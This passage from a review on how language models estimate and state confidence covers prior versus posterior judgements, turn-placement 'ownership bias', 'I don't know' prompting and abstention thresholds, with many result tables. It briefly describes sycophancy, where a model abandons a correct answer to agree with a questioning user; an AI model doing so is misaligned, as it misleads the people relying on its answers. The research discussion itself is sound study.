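| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

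The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic items quite well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On LAMBADA, it gave almost everything a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

The team also tested whether P(IK) reflected a model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question, using two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. These results don't measure how well the untrained True/False prompt works, and it would be misleading to compare the two methods as if both were prompts.

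### What each judgement is supposed to estimate

A prior and a posterior judgement can give different numbers for the same question and both be correct. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define the two quantities as

p_question = P(c = 1 | x)

p_answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ).

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning the model writes before answering, ŷ is the answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. p_question covers all the answers the model might sample, while p_answer concerns only the one it did sample. If both are exact, the average of p_answer over the model's possible answers equals p_question.

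If a model answers a question correctly on seven runs out of ten, the best prior estimate is 0.7 on every run, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A perfect posterior judge would give 1 on the seven correct runs and 0 on the other three, with no error. No prior estimate could do better than 0.21, because the question alone can't show which answer the model will sample on a given run.

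With greedy decoding, the model should give the same answer on every run, so the question already determines whether it will be right. In principle, a prior judgement could then be as good as a posterior one. If asking afterwards still works better, the most likely reason is that the model can use the finished answer, and any reasoning it wrote, instead of having to predict them. The improvement can't come from learning which of several possible answers came up.

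### Prompted confidence before and after answering

In July 2026, Kale compared the confidence of seven models before and after answering, using greedy decoding. Each model first estimated its chance of success as a percentage, then answered the question in a separate call, and finally gave the percentage probability that its answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC of these stated percentages, without a trained estimator.

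| Model | Factual, before | Factual, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 (7B) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

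On factual questions, every model judged its answers better after giving them than before, by 0.04 to 0.08. Most of these gains are no larger than the variation Kale reports for each figure, about 0.05, but all seven are positive. The improvement is useful but modest. Even after answering, GPT-5.4 gave a right answer a higher percentage than a wrong one only about 61% of the time.

Kale concludes that the largest improvements come in maths. For AUROC, that depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from chance level to 0.79, while the other six models gained 0.02 to 0.04. Among the five open models, the average gain was smaller in maths (0.03) than on factual questions (0.05). The calibration results support the claim a little better, since all seven models had a lower ECE after answering maths problems, by 0.03 to 0.08. On factual questions, calibration barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude,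 though Mistral Nemo's ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

The two prompts differ in wording as well as timing. Only the earlier one includes an instruction to consider the number of steps and possible failure modes, so some of the gain on factual questions could come from dropping that instruction.

Asking afterwards doesn't always help. On logic puzzles and other reasoning questions, it lowered Claude's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.70. A model that has just written a plausible but faulty argument may be more likely to judge its wrong answer correct.

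Kale's October 2026 paper, *Beyond Calibration*, is hard to count as a second test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its English results for factual and maths questions match the July figures after rounding, although the papers describe different questions. For the factual questions, the July paper lists TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA as sources, and the October paper lists only TriviaQA. For maths, the July paper lists three standard problem sets, and the October paper lists RealMath, which comes from an online mathematics forum. In the July paper, Claude's ECE on logic questions improved from 0.34 to 0.27 after it answered, but in the October paper it worsened from 0.34 to 0.47. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the English factual and maths figures are best treated as one set of results, and the logic figures as unreliable.

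The new material in the October paper is about Marathi, a language of western India. Translating the questions into Marathi usually changed calibration only slightly. Models found it much harder to judge their answers to 201 new questions about local events, written by native speakers.

| Local Marathi questions | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
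| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Seeing the answer improved calibration far more here than on English trivia, but the models were much worse calibrated to begin with. Even after Claude saw the answer, its ECE was more than three times the 0.077 it had on the English questions. The local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so the paper does not attribute the whole gap to local knowledge.

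Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. When a model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, its average confidence was 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after. The posterior confidence was rightly lower, but a system that answered whenever confidence exceeded 0.5 would probably still have given most of these wrong answers.

There may be better ways to judge a finished answer than having the model state a percentage. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* compared several methods on five sets of factual questions, using the same maths-trained Qwen3-8B. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.612 for a percentage stated together with the answer and 0.694 for P(True). The average probability of the answer's own tokens reached 0.717 without asking the model anything. Checking how many of ten sampled answers agreed reached 0.739, but generating them took roughly ten times as much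 computation. All four methods were badly overconfident: P(True) averaged 0.815 when only 31.1% of the answers were right.

### Trained estimators before and after answering

Researchers have also trained estimators for use before and after the model answers. Because these learn from graded answers, their scores don't show what a prompt alone can achieve, but they can show whether useful information becomes available once the model has answered.

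| Trained estimator | Questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, average of five open models | Factual | 0.696 | 0.756 |
| Linear probes, average of five open models | Maths | 0.634 | 0.668 |
| Companion network, Qwen3-8B | Factual | 0.650 | 0.725 |
| Companion network, Qwen3-8B | Maths | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| Confidence trained into a 7B model | TriviaQA | 0.606 | 0.840 |
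| Confidence trained into a 30B model | TriviaQA | 0.495 | 0.868 |

Kale's probes gain 0.06 on factual questions, about the same as stated percentages do in the same five models. The two differ more in overall AUROC. After the model answered, the best probe's AUROC was about 0.10 higher than the stated percentage's, so the finished answer leaves information in the hidden states that the model doesn't put into its percentage.

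The companion network from *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* is a small separate network that takes the model's hidden states as input and outputs a confidence. The team trained it only on maths problems, so the factual questions also test whether it carries over to a new subject. Its calibration carried over far better when the answer was available. The ECE was 0.124 on maths and 0.268 on factual questions before answering, and 0.103 and 0.104 after. According to the paper, this comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the answer, because the two versions also had different training targets and obtained their hidden states differently.

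Generating the answer accounted for almost all of the 58 to 230 seconds it took to get an estimate after the answer. The network needed only about 0.2 milliseconds, so this kind of posterior check adds almost no time if the system is going to produce an answer anyway. In that case, *Beyond Calibration* points out, a prompted check adds one short query. Asking first saves a lot of time only when a low estimate stops the system from generating an answer.

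The last two rows of the table come from Finlay and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train models to write their confidence as part of the reply. Two of their comparison methods differed in where the model wrote the number, one before the reasoning and the other after the answer. Both used the same target, the share of sampled answers to the question that were correct, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The method that put the number after the answer ranked answers far better. With the 30-billion-parameter model, both methods had an ECE of 0.183 on TriviaQA, so measuring only calibration would have missed this difference.

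Part of that difference may be a failure of training. Finlay and colleagues found that the early estimate tended to get stuck on a few values when they trained it together with the other objectives. An AUROC of 0.495 looks like such a case, so the question may still contain information about whether the model will succeed.

Their own method, CALIBER, avoids this by first training the early estimate alone. The model then learns to write both numbers. The target for the first is the share of answers to the question that are correct, and the target for the second is whether the particular answer is correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second number had an ECE of 0.082 on TriviaQA, which rose to 0.128 when the team swapped the two targets. But on the maths problems used for selecting models, the swapped version of that model had a slightly lower ECE (0.024 against 0.028), so matching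 the targets helped mainly on unfamiliar questions.

Confidence after answering also stayed fairly close to confidence before reasoning. Across three sets of questions unlike the training problems, the smaller model on average raised its confidence by 5.0 points after a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one.

### The same answer, in the assistant's turn or the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. A program that builds a posterior prompt can leave the model's answer in the original assistant turn or paste it into a user message.

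Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models rate an answer differently when it appears in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, placed each of the four options in one turn and then the other, and asked how likely the option was to be correct. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

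The table shows how many points higher average confidence was when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The last row covers one closed model, GPT-5.2, which was tested only on MMLU.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
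| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, the stated percentage rose by 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 35.4 for the larger Qwen3. Adding up the four confidences for one question shows the overconfidence. They should total 100%, since only one option is correct, but the average total was between about 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's turn.

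The paper calls this an "ownership bias" and suggests that the model trusts its own generation process. But on the main MMLU test, the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including at least three wrong ones, and the model may never have produced most of them. The answer's position in the conversation raised the confidence, whether or not the model had chosen that answer. The results without listed options make it less likely that this effect is limited to multiple choice.

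Moving the answer to the user's turn is easy, and it reduced ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. For the last two methods, the reduction almost exactly matches the drop in average confidence, so most of the benefit seems to come from lowering overall confidence, which was too high. The team measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, none of which shows whether the model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a fixed threshold, lower confidence should lead to rejecting more wrong answers but also more right ones, and judging whether that trade-off is worthwhile would require comparing K and U.

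Many posterior prompts also fall between the two conditions. *Beyond Calibration*, for example, pastes the answer into the new prompt but labels it "Your answer". The experiment with turns doesn't show whether such a label alone raises confidence.

### "Are you sure?" is a different request

A neutral posterior prompt keeps the answer fixed and asks the model to judge it. The one in *Beyond Calibration* also tells the model not to attempt the problem again. If a user instead asks "Are you sure?" in a conversation, the model writes a new reply, in which it may defend, withdraw or replace its answer. The question can also suggest that the user thinks the answer is wrong. The model may then change a correct answer to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

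The difference lies in the replies the prompt allows, not in the word "sure". Chen and colleagues' posterior prompt also asks whether the model is sure, but it allows only Sure or Unsure as a reply. That reply can lead the system to withhold a right answer, but not to replace it with a wrong one. Asking the model whether it is sure could still make it more doubtful than asking it to label the answer True or False.

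Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy. If the models were mainly deferring to the user, they should have given more confidence to answers in the user's turn than to answers in their own, but they gave less. However, the user in that experiment never objects, and the model has no chance to revise its answer. A model could be overconfident about text in its own turn and still back down when questioned. Kale's experiments don't challenge the model's answers either. These studies therefore don't show how often the models of 2026 withdraw correct answers when asked "Are you sure?"

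A test of reversals would have to count changes in both directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and, when challenged on all of them, changes 8 right answers to wrong ones and 12 wrong answers to right ones. It has kept 32 of its 40 right answers, so K is 80%, and changed 12 of its 60 wrong ones, so U is 20%. S is therefore 50%, the same as for always answering, even though accuracy rises from 40% to 44%.

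If the system had instead treated those 20 changed answers as a sign of doubt and withheld them, it would have given 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, accepting the revised answers scores 44 − 56L and withholding them scores 32 − 48L, so withholding is better when L exceeds 1.5.

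## What do permission and examples of "I don't know" change?

A prompt can include an instruction that permits the model to answer "I don't know", but this leaves the model to work out what counts as not knowing. In-context IDK uses worked examples, which can give the model information about its own errors if the prompt writer has checked which questions it gets wrong. The main comparison of the two methods dates from 2023 and used models released in 2022 and 2023, so its scores don't describe current systems.

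### Permission in one sentence

The added sentence makes the tokens that begin "I don't know" more probable, which in effect lowers the threshold for abstaining. Nobody chooses this threshold, and the wording can shift it.

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen and colleagues told the model to reply only "I don't know" if it was not sure it knew the answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) told the model to give that reply if it didn't know the answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) called the reply "appropriate" when the model didn't know, and supplied an apologetic sentence for it to use. A model with a fairly good guess could reasonably offer that guess under the last two wordings but withhold it under the first.

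Cheng and colleagues tried their instruction on the smaller Llama 2 chat model. Without it, the model almost never used phrases such as "not sure". The instruction helped "to some extent", but the model still refused many questions it knew and answered many it didn't. They counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right, so some of the "unknown" questions were ones the model usually got right. The team then tried fine-tuning, which raised the share of correct decisions to as much as 78.96%.

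Yang and colleagues, who also used Llama 2 chat models, similarly found that prompts alone were not enough and that small changes of wording easily altered the results. Their two measures resemble K and U. The prudence score is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, leaving out any it now answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score is the share of known questions that it refuses. Subtracting the over-conservativeness score from 100% gives a slightly higher figure than K, because known questions that the model now answers wrongly don't lower it. The team also noticed that a model occasionally apologizes for not knowing and gives the right answer in the same reply, which a program searching for apologies would score as an abstention.

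### Building examples from the model's own mistakes

Cohen and colleagues found examples for the prompt in their paper on crawling by giving GPT-3 a subject and a relation, such as a person and "place of birth", and comparing its answer with Wikidata, a public database of facts. They could then use queries it answered correctly as examples with answers, and queries it failed as examples of "I don't know".

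The finished prompts show how this differs from marking hard questions. One query asks for the mother of Kristin von der Goltz. The team's ordinary prompt, which has only answered examples, gives the answer as Kirsti Hjort, while the prompt with unknowns gives it as "Don't know". That label means only that GPT-3 failed to produce the answer.

The labels therefore apply only to the model whose answers were graded. A newer model that can answer questions about Kirsti Hjort would need a new prompt, made from its own graded answers. Grading errors also carry over into the prompt. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer, the prompt will label a question the model can answer as one it can't.

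The team measured the effect on 20 subjects, including Alan Turing and the Boston Celtics. With greedy decoding, the share of facts that were true rose from 77.5% to 82.9%, but the number of true facts per subject fell from 12.5 to 10.2. Those averages imply that false facts fell from about 3.6 to 2.1 per subject, so the prompt removed roughly 2.3 true facts and 1.5 false ones. K would be about 82% and U about 42%. These figures are rough because precision varied far more between subjects than between prompts.

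The loss of true facts grew when the program used each answer as the subject of further queries, because each withheld fact also removed whatever the program would have found by following it. The number of true facts per subject fell from 87.8 to 45.8. Rewording the queries recovered some of the lost facts. The full method asked about each subject and relation under several names and accepted an answer only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it. With one round of queries, it found 13.0 true facts per subject with 88.3% precision, better on both measures than the ordinary prompt.

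### Three prompts, one set of claims

*LM vs LM* compares these prompts directly. Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and LAMA, a set of facts with a word or name to fill in. The model first stated its answer as a claim. The team then used a posterior prompt to ask whether it was sure, Yes or No. The permission and in-context prompts repeated the original question, and the team counted "I don't know" as a rejection of the earlier claim. For in-context IDK, they chose the "I don't know" examples at random from questions the model had failed to answer correctly.

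The paper reports precision and recall at detecting wrong claims, which convert to K and U. For example, ChatGPT with permission on TriviaQA made 772 right claims and 228 wrong ones. Its recall was 66.5%, so it rejected 152 wrong claims, and U is 67%. Its precision was 48.7%, so it rejected about 311 claims in total, of which the other 159 were right. K is therefore (772 − 159)/772, or 79%. K here counts right claims that the model did not reject, whether or not it would give the same answer again.

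The table applies this to every combination. Each cell gives K, U and S in percent.

| Model and questions | Are you sure? | Permission | In-context IDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 99 / 25 / 62 | 87 / 52 / 70 | – |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 99 / 18 / 58 | 79 / 67 / 73 | – |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 96 / 29 / 62 | 68 / 61 / 64 | – |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 88 / 36 / 62 | 69 / 61 / 65 | – |
| GPT-3, LAMA | 98 / 18 / 58 | 86 / 42 / 64 | 95 / 46 / 71 |
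| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 98 / 20 / 59 | 83 / 46 / 64 | 93 / 50 / 71 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 93 / 21 / 57 | 71 / 45 / 58 | 75 / 58 / 67 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 90 / 23 / 56 | 56 / 38 / 47 | 86 / 38 / 62 |
| LLaMA (7B), LAMA | 80 / 38 / 59 | 76 / 45 / 60 | 68 / 49 / 58 |
| LLaMA (7B), TriviaQA | 75 / 36 / 55 | 79 / 33 / 56 | 61 / 53 / 57 |
| LLaMA (7B), Natural Questions | 88 / 15 / 52 | 87 / 12 / 49 | 47 / 53 / 50 |
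| LLaMA (7B), PopQA | 86 / 14 / 50 | 75 / 17 / 46 | 25 / 50 / 38 |

For ChatGPT and GPT-3, the paper has a second table showing how well the model accepted right claims under each prompt, which can be used to check the first. The two tables agree closely except for ChatGPT with permission on Natural Questions, where the second gives a K of 88.7% instead of 68%. A precision of 82.5% in the first table, instead of the printed 62.5%, would reconcile them and raise S to 75%. The LLaMA figures can't be checked this way because the paper has no second table for that model.

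ChatGPT has no in-context results because, according to the paper, it often failed to understand the task. The paper doesn't describe what went wrong.

Permission gave ChatGPT a higher S than asking whether it was sure, but which is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On TriviaQA, asking removed 10 right answers and 41 wrong ones, while permission removed 159 right and 152 wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, permission scores 537, compared with 544 for always answering and 575 for asking. Permission scores higher than asking only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.3 points.

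GPT-3 did better with examples than with permission on all four sets, by 7 to 15 points of S. On TriviaQA, it rejected 118 wrong claims and 128 right ones with permission, and 128 wrong claims and 53 right ones with examples. With examples, it therefore abstained less often and much more accurately. On PopQA, permission was slightly worse than abstaining at random, since GPT-3 rejected 44% of its right claims and 38% of its wrong ones.

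Examples helped LLaMA, a base model, very little. On TriviaQA, they raised its rejections from 27% of claims to 46%, but S rose by only one point. On Natural Questions, it rejected the same share of its right and wrong claims, 53%. On PopQA, 75.1% of the claims were wrong, so random rejections would have been correct that often, but only 66.8% of LLaMA's were. Either the examples misled it or the table contains another error.

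Ren and colleagues' prior prompt also gave the model permission to abstain. With it, the same version of GPT-3 had a K of 95% and a U of 13% on TriviaQA, compared with 83% and 46% here. The two studies used different samples and grading, but the wording probably contributed, since Ren and colleagues' prompt invited the model to abstain when it could not answer, while the prompt here invited it to abstain whenever it was not sure.

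The paper tested these prompts as baselines for its own method, which also uses only prompts and needs no labelled examples. One model acts as an examiner and questions the model that made a claim, looking for contradictions. For example, when asked about its claim that Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb, GPT-3 answered that he was born in Oranienbaum, in Russia. With three examinations per claim and a majority vote, GPT-3 examining itself reached a K of 95% and a U of 72% on TriviaQA. Each examination took six or seven questions on average, so the method takes far more computation than adding a sentence to a prompt. It also tends to fail when the model's errors are consistent with one another. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six), repeated the error under questioning and then, as examiner, accepted the claim.

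### What examples could be teaching

The contrast between GPT-3 and LLaMA suggests that the same kind of prompt can teach models different things. A model might learn only how often to abstain, as LLaMA seems to have done on Natural Questions. If half the examples are unknown, such a model may abstain on about half the new questions, regardless of which ones it can answer, and S will stay near 50%.

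A model might instead learn which kinds of question go with "Don't know". In the crawling prompt, four of the five "Don't know" examples concern obscure people, while two of the five answered ones concern Nicolas Cage and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. A model that abstained on every name it rarely saw in training could do quite well, because it is most likely to lack rare facts. But the answered examples also include the choir conductor and organist Wolfgang Sauseng and the Italian town of Monte Cremasco, so fame alone doesn't separate the two groups.

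The most useful thing a model could learn from the examples is to tell which questions it can answer. It would learn to say "I don't know" in response to some internal sign that it lacks the answer. If it also used "I don't know" correctly on kinds of question the examples didn't cover, that would be evidence that it had learned this.

The prompt in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* could hardly teach a model the boundary of its knowledge. Only one of its four examples is labelled unknown, and one example can't establish a pattern. That example asks who leads the Catholic Church, which may be the easiest question of the four, and the paper doesn't explain the choice. If the model does know who the pope is, the example labels a known fact as unknown. The paper's low in-context scores, including a U of 1.5% for the larger Llama 2 on TriviaQA,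 are therefore weak evidence against examples chosen from a model's real mistakes.

### Retrieving examples from the model's record

Lv, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Whether LLMs Know If They Know*, chose the examples separately for each question. Their method, Debiased Historical In-Context Learning, asks the model to output "true" if it can answer and "false" if it can't, so it combines a prior prompt with examples. They used it to decide when to search for documents.

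They first built a record of the model's successes and failures. Llama 2 answered 50,000 TriviaQA training questions and 10,000 questions whose answers change over time, ten times each. A question was labeled "true" only if all ten answers were right. For a new question, the program finds the 20 most similar ones in the record and puts them in the prompt with their labels. In an example from the paper with only ten retrieved questions, the new question is which actress was voted Miss Greenwich Village in 1942. The retrieved questions cover topics such as 1940s films and Greenwich Village, and six are labeled "false". The model correctly predicted that it couldn't answer.

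A further step corrects the model's bias towards one label. At each example, the program reads the scores that the model gives to "true" and "false" just before the label appears. In the paper's illustration, one example has the label "false", but the model scores "true" at 12.2 and "false" at 8.0, an error of 4.2. The other "false" example has no error, so the average error for that label is 2.1. The program then shifts the scores for the new question by 2.1 in favour of "false". The printed formula subtracts the average from the score for "false", which would make the bias worse, so the sign is probably a mistake. The correction requires access to the model's scores.

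To measure the effect, the team collected 6,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. Because the split is even, the share of correct judgements equals S, and K and U can be calculated from S and the number of "true" replies. The table shows results for the smaller Llama 2 with different pairs of label words, with the label for known questions first in each pair.

| Labels | K / U / S, no examples | K / U / S, full method |
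|---|---|---|
| true / false | 100 / 0 / 50 | 76 / 58 / 67 |
| 1 / 2 | 100 / 0 / 50 | 57 / 79 / 68 |
| bar / foo | 88 / 18 / 53 | 58 / 78 / 68 |

Without examples, the model replied "true" to 5,996 of the 6,000 questions. (The larger version replied "false" to over 75%, though a later passage in the paper swaps the two models.) With retrieved examples and the correction, S rose to 67% or 68% whatever the labels, compared with 70% for a separately trained classifier. But changing the labels from "true" and "false" to "1" and "2" lowered K by 19 points and raised U by 20, with almost no change in how well the model told the two groups apart.

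The model did well with "bar" and "foo", which mean nothing here, so it must have learned from the examples which word went with which kind of question. A further test on TriviaQA shows that words' ordinary meanings still interfere. In that test, the model searched for documents whenever it judged that it couldn't answer. It got 62.15% right if it never searched and 68.73% if it always did, so searching for a random half of the questions would give about 65.4%. The last column shows how far each version beat searching for the same share of questions chosen at random.

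| Labels and examples | Questions searched | Final accuracy | Points above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 49.8% | 68.5% | 3.1 |
| yes / no | 43.2% | 67.9% | 2.9 |
| 1 / 2 | 57.7% | 68.8% | 2.9 |
| ore / ile | 68.4% | 68.8% | 2.1 |
| false / true (meanings reversed) | 47.0% | 66.8% | 1.5 |
| true / false, 20 fixed random examples | 25.1% | 66.8% | 3.0 |

Reversing the labels, so that "false" meant the model could answer, halved the gain. With the larger Llama 2, it also raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 46.8% to 80.6%.

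The last row shows a test without a record to search. The team drew 20 examples at random from the TriviaQA training questions and used the same 20 for every new question. The model searched half as often as it did with similar examples, but beat random searching by about the same margin. On WebQuestions, a different question set, the same 20 examples worked nearly as well as retrieved ones, with a margin of 1.5 points compared with 1.6 for retrieved examples. This weakens the idea that the model merely copies the label of the nearest example. However, the model may still have learned a general rule about which questions look hard, and the team tried only one random draw.

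On questions about changing facts, neither version beat random searching. With similar examples, the model searched on 91.6% of the questions and answered 32.9% correctly, about the same as if it had searched at random at that rate. The prompt tells the model to output "false" if a question mentions something recent, so the model may have been following that instruction instead of judging what it knew.

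Most of the overall gain comes from the examples. Without the correction for bias, accuracy averaged over the three question sets fell only from 53.7% to 53.1%. With neither examples nor correction, it fell to 46.1%, almost the same as the accuracy when the model never searched, because the model hardly ever responded that it couldn't answer.

Two smaller tests without examples show that surface features can strongly influence these judgements. The team took 1,000 questions that the model could answer and swapped a name in each for one from another question, which usually produced nonsense. The smaller Llama 2 still judged 45% of the altered questions answerable, and the larger one 24%. When the team put an irrelevant rare word such as "Atramentous" in front of 100 questions the model could answer, the model judged 69% of them unanswerable. Labelled examples might correct such errors, but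 they could also reinforce them if the unknown examples contain unusual words.

Lv and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 5 to 70. Accuracy was highest with 20 examples for the smaller model and 25 for the larger. Both models searched less as the number of examples grew, until the effect levelled off at around 40, so adding examples also changes how readily a model answers.

None of these teams reports varying the share of unknown examples or their order. Unknown examples made up half of the crawling prompt and a quarter of the Catholic Church prompt, while Lv and colleagues used whatever share their search returned. A simple test would keep the same questions in the prompt and shuffle their labels. If the model then abstained just as often and S stayed the same, it would have learned nothing from the original labels about what it knows.

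## Can a stated confidence number decide when to abstain?

When a prompt permits "I don't know" or includes worked examples, the model still determines how confident it must be to answer. When the prompt asks for a confidence number, the operator sets that threshold, and a program withholds any answer whose stated probability falls below it. Depending on the threshold, a system can therefore answer almost everything or almost nothing from the same set of replies.

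To choose a threshold, the operator needs questions with reference answers. The model answers each question and states its confidence, a grader marks the answers, and the operator tries every stated value as the threshold. The operator might choose the value that gives the highest S, or the one that earns the most points at a given penalty L, and then applies it to new questions. In this section, the model states its confidence with or after the answer, and a program compares that number with the threshold. The model can also state the number before it answers, or the prompt can give the threshold and have the model make the comparison.

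### When replies take only three values

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model knows 40 of 100 questions and always states a confidence of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 26 | 44 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

If the system gives every answer with confidence at or above the threshold, the operator can choose from three policies, apart from never answering.

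| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | K | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 38 | 52 | 95% | 13% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 30% | 87% | 58% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 cuts the number of answers from 90 to 20. A threshold of 0.95 has the same effect as 1.0, because no reply falls between 0.9 and 1.0. To answer about half the questions, the system would have to choose at random among the 70 replies of 0.9. A small change in the penalty for wrong answers can cause the same drop in answers by shifting the best threshold from 0.9 to 1.0. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses 0.5, a threshold of 0.9 scores 12 points and a threshold of 1.0 scores 8. If each wrong answer loses 0.6, the scores are 6.8 and 7.2.

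The stated numbers are also much too high, averaging 0.91 when 40% of the answers are right. A lookup table that replaces 0.8 with 0.20, 0.9 with 0.37 and 1.0 with 0.60 lowers the ECE on these questions from 0.51 to zero. But the three groups stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.61 and the operator has the same three policies to choose from.

Rescaling does let us set the threshold from the penalty alone. At L = 1 the threshold is 0.5. Every original number passes it, but after rescaling only the top group's number does. But temperature scaling, applied to the two outcomes right and wrong, would not work in this example, because it keeps 0.9 above 0.5 and leaves 1.0 unchanged.

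### The first studies, from 2022 and 2023

In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so a correct "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label if the model failed most two-digit multiplications. They trained the model on about 10,000 additions and subtractions, then tested it on multiplication and division, and on problems with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

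On the problems with several right answers, the stated numbers had a better Brier score (0.220) than a constant number chosen on the training problems (0.341). On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 0.155 and the constant scored 0.153, so the model did no better than a constant, which can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model was also underconfident on the problems with several right answers, because its median accuracy was 65% there, against 21% on the training problems, and its confidence had not risen enough to match. Lin and colleagues suspected that the model could only output numbers that had appeared in its training data.

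Tian and colleagues skipped the training and asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. They compared this number with the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. On TriviaQA, using the stated number instead of that share lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Much more overconfidence remained on TruthfulQA, where ECE fell only from 0.451 to 0.389 for ChatGPT and from 0.445 to 0.350 for GPT-4.

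The stated number was not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the share of questions answered barely changed for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on TriviaQA. It fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These results support the paper's claim about calibration more than they support using the number to abstain.

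In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested harder questions, including arithmetic, law and ethics, and found worse results. The table gives averages over eight question sets for prompts that simply asked for an answer and a confidence number.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.436 | 0.564 |
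| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Most of the stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that stated confidence is useful for deciding when to abstain. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but any confidence threshold would either accept every answer or withhold them all.

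Xiong and colleagues then sampled five answers from GPT-3.5 and used the share that agreed with the original answer as the confidence score. This raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, which requires chaining several facts. The average over five datasets rose from 0.56 to 0.73. This score is also coarse, since agreement among five answers has at most six values, but here it tracked correctness more closely than the stated number did. It takes about five times the computation.

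The team tried two ways of combining repeated answers with the model's statements about them. The first weights each sampled answer by its stated confidence. The second ignores the confidence numbers and uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses. It gives each answer u a value P_u, fitted so that u comes before v with probability P_u/(P_u + P_v). With GPT-4 on six sets, the second method had an average ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement, while AUROC barely changed (0.676 against 0.669).

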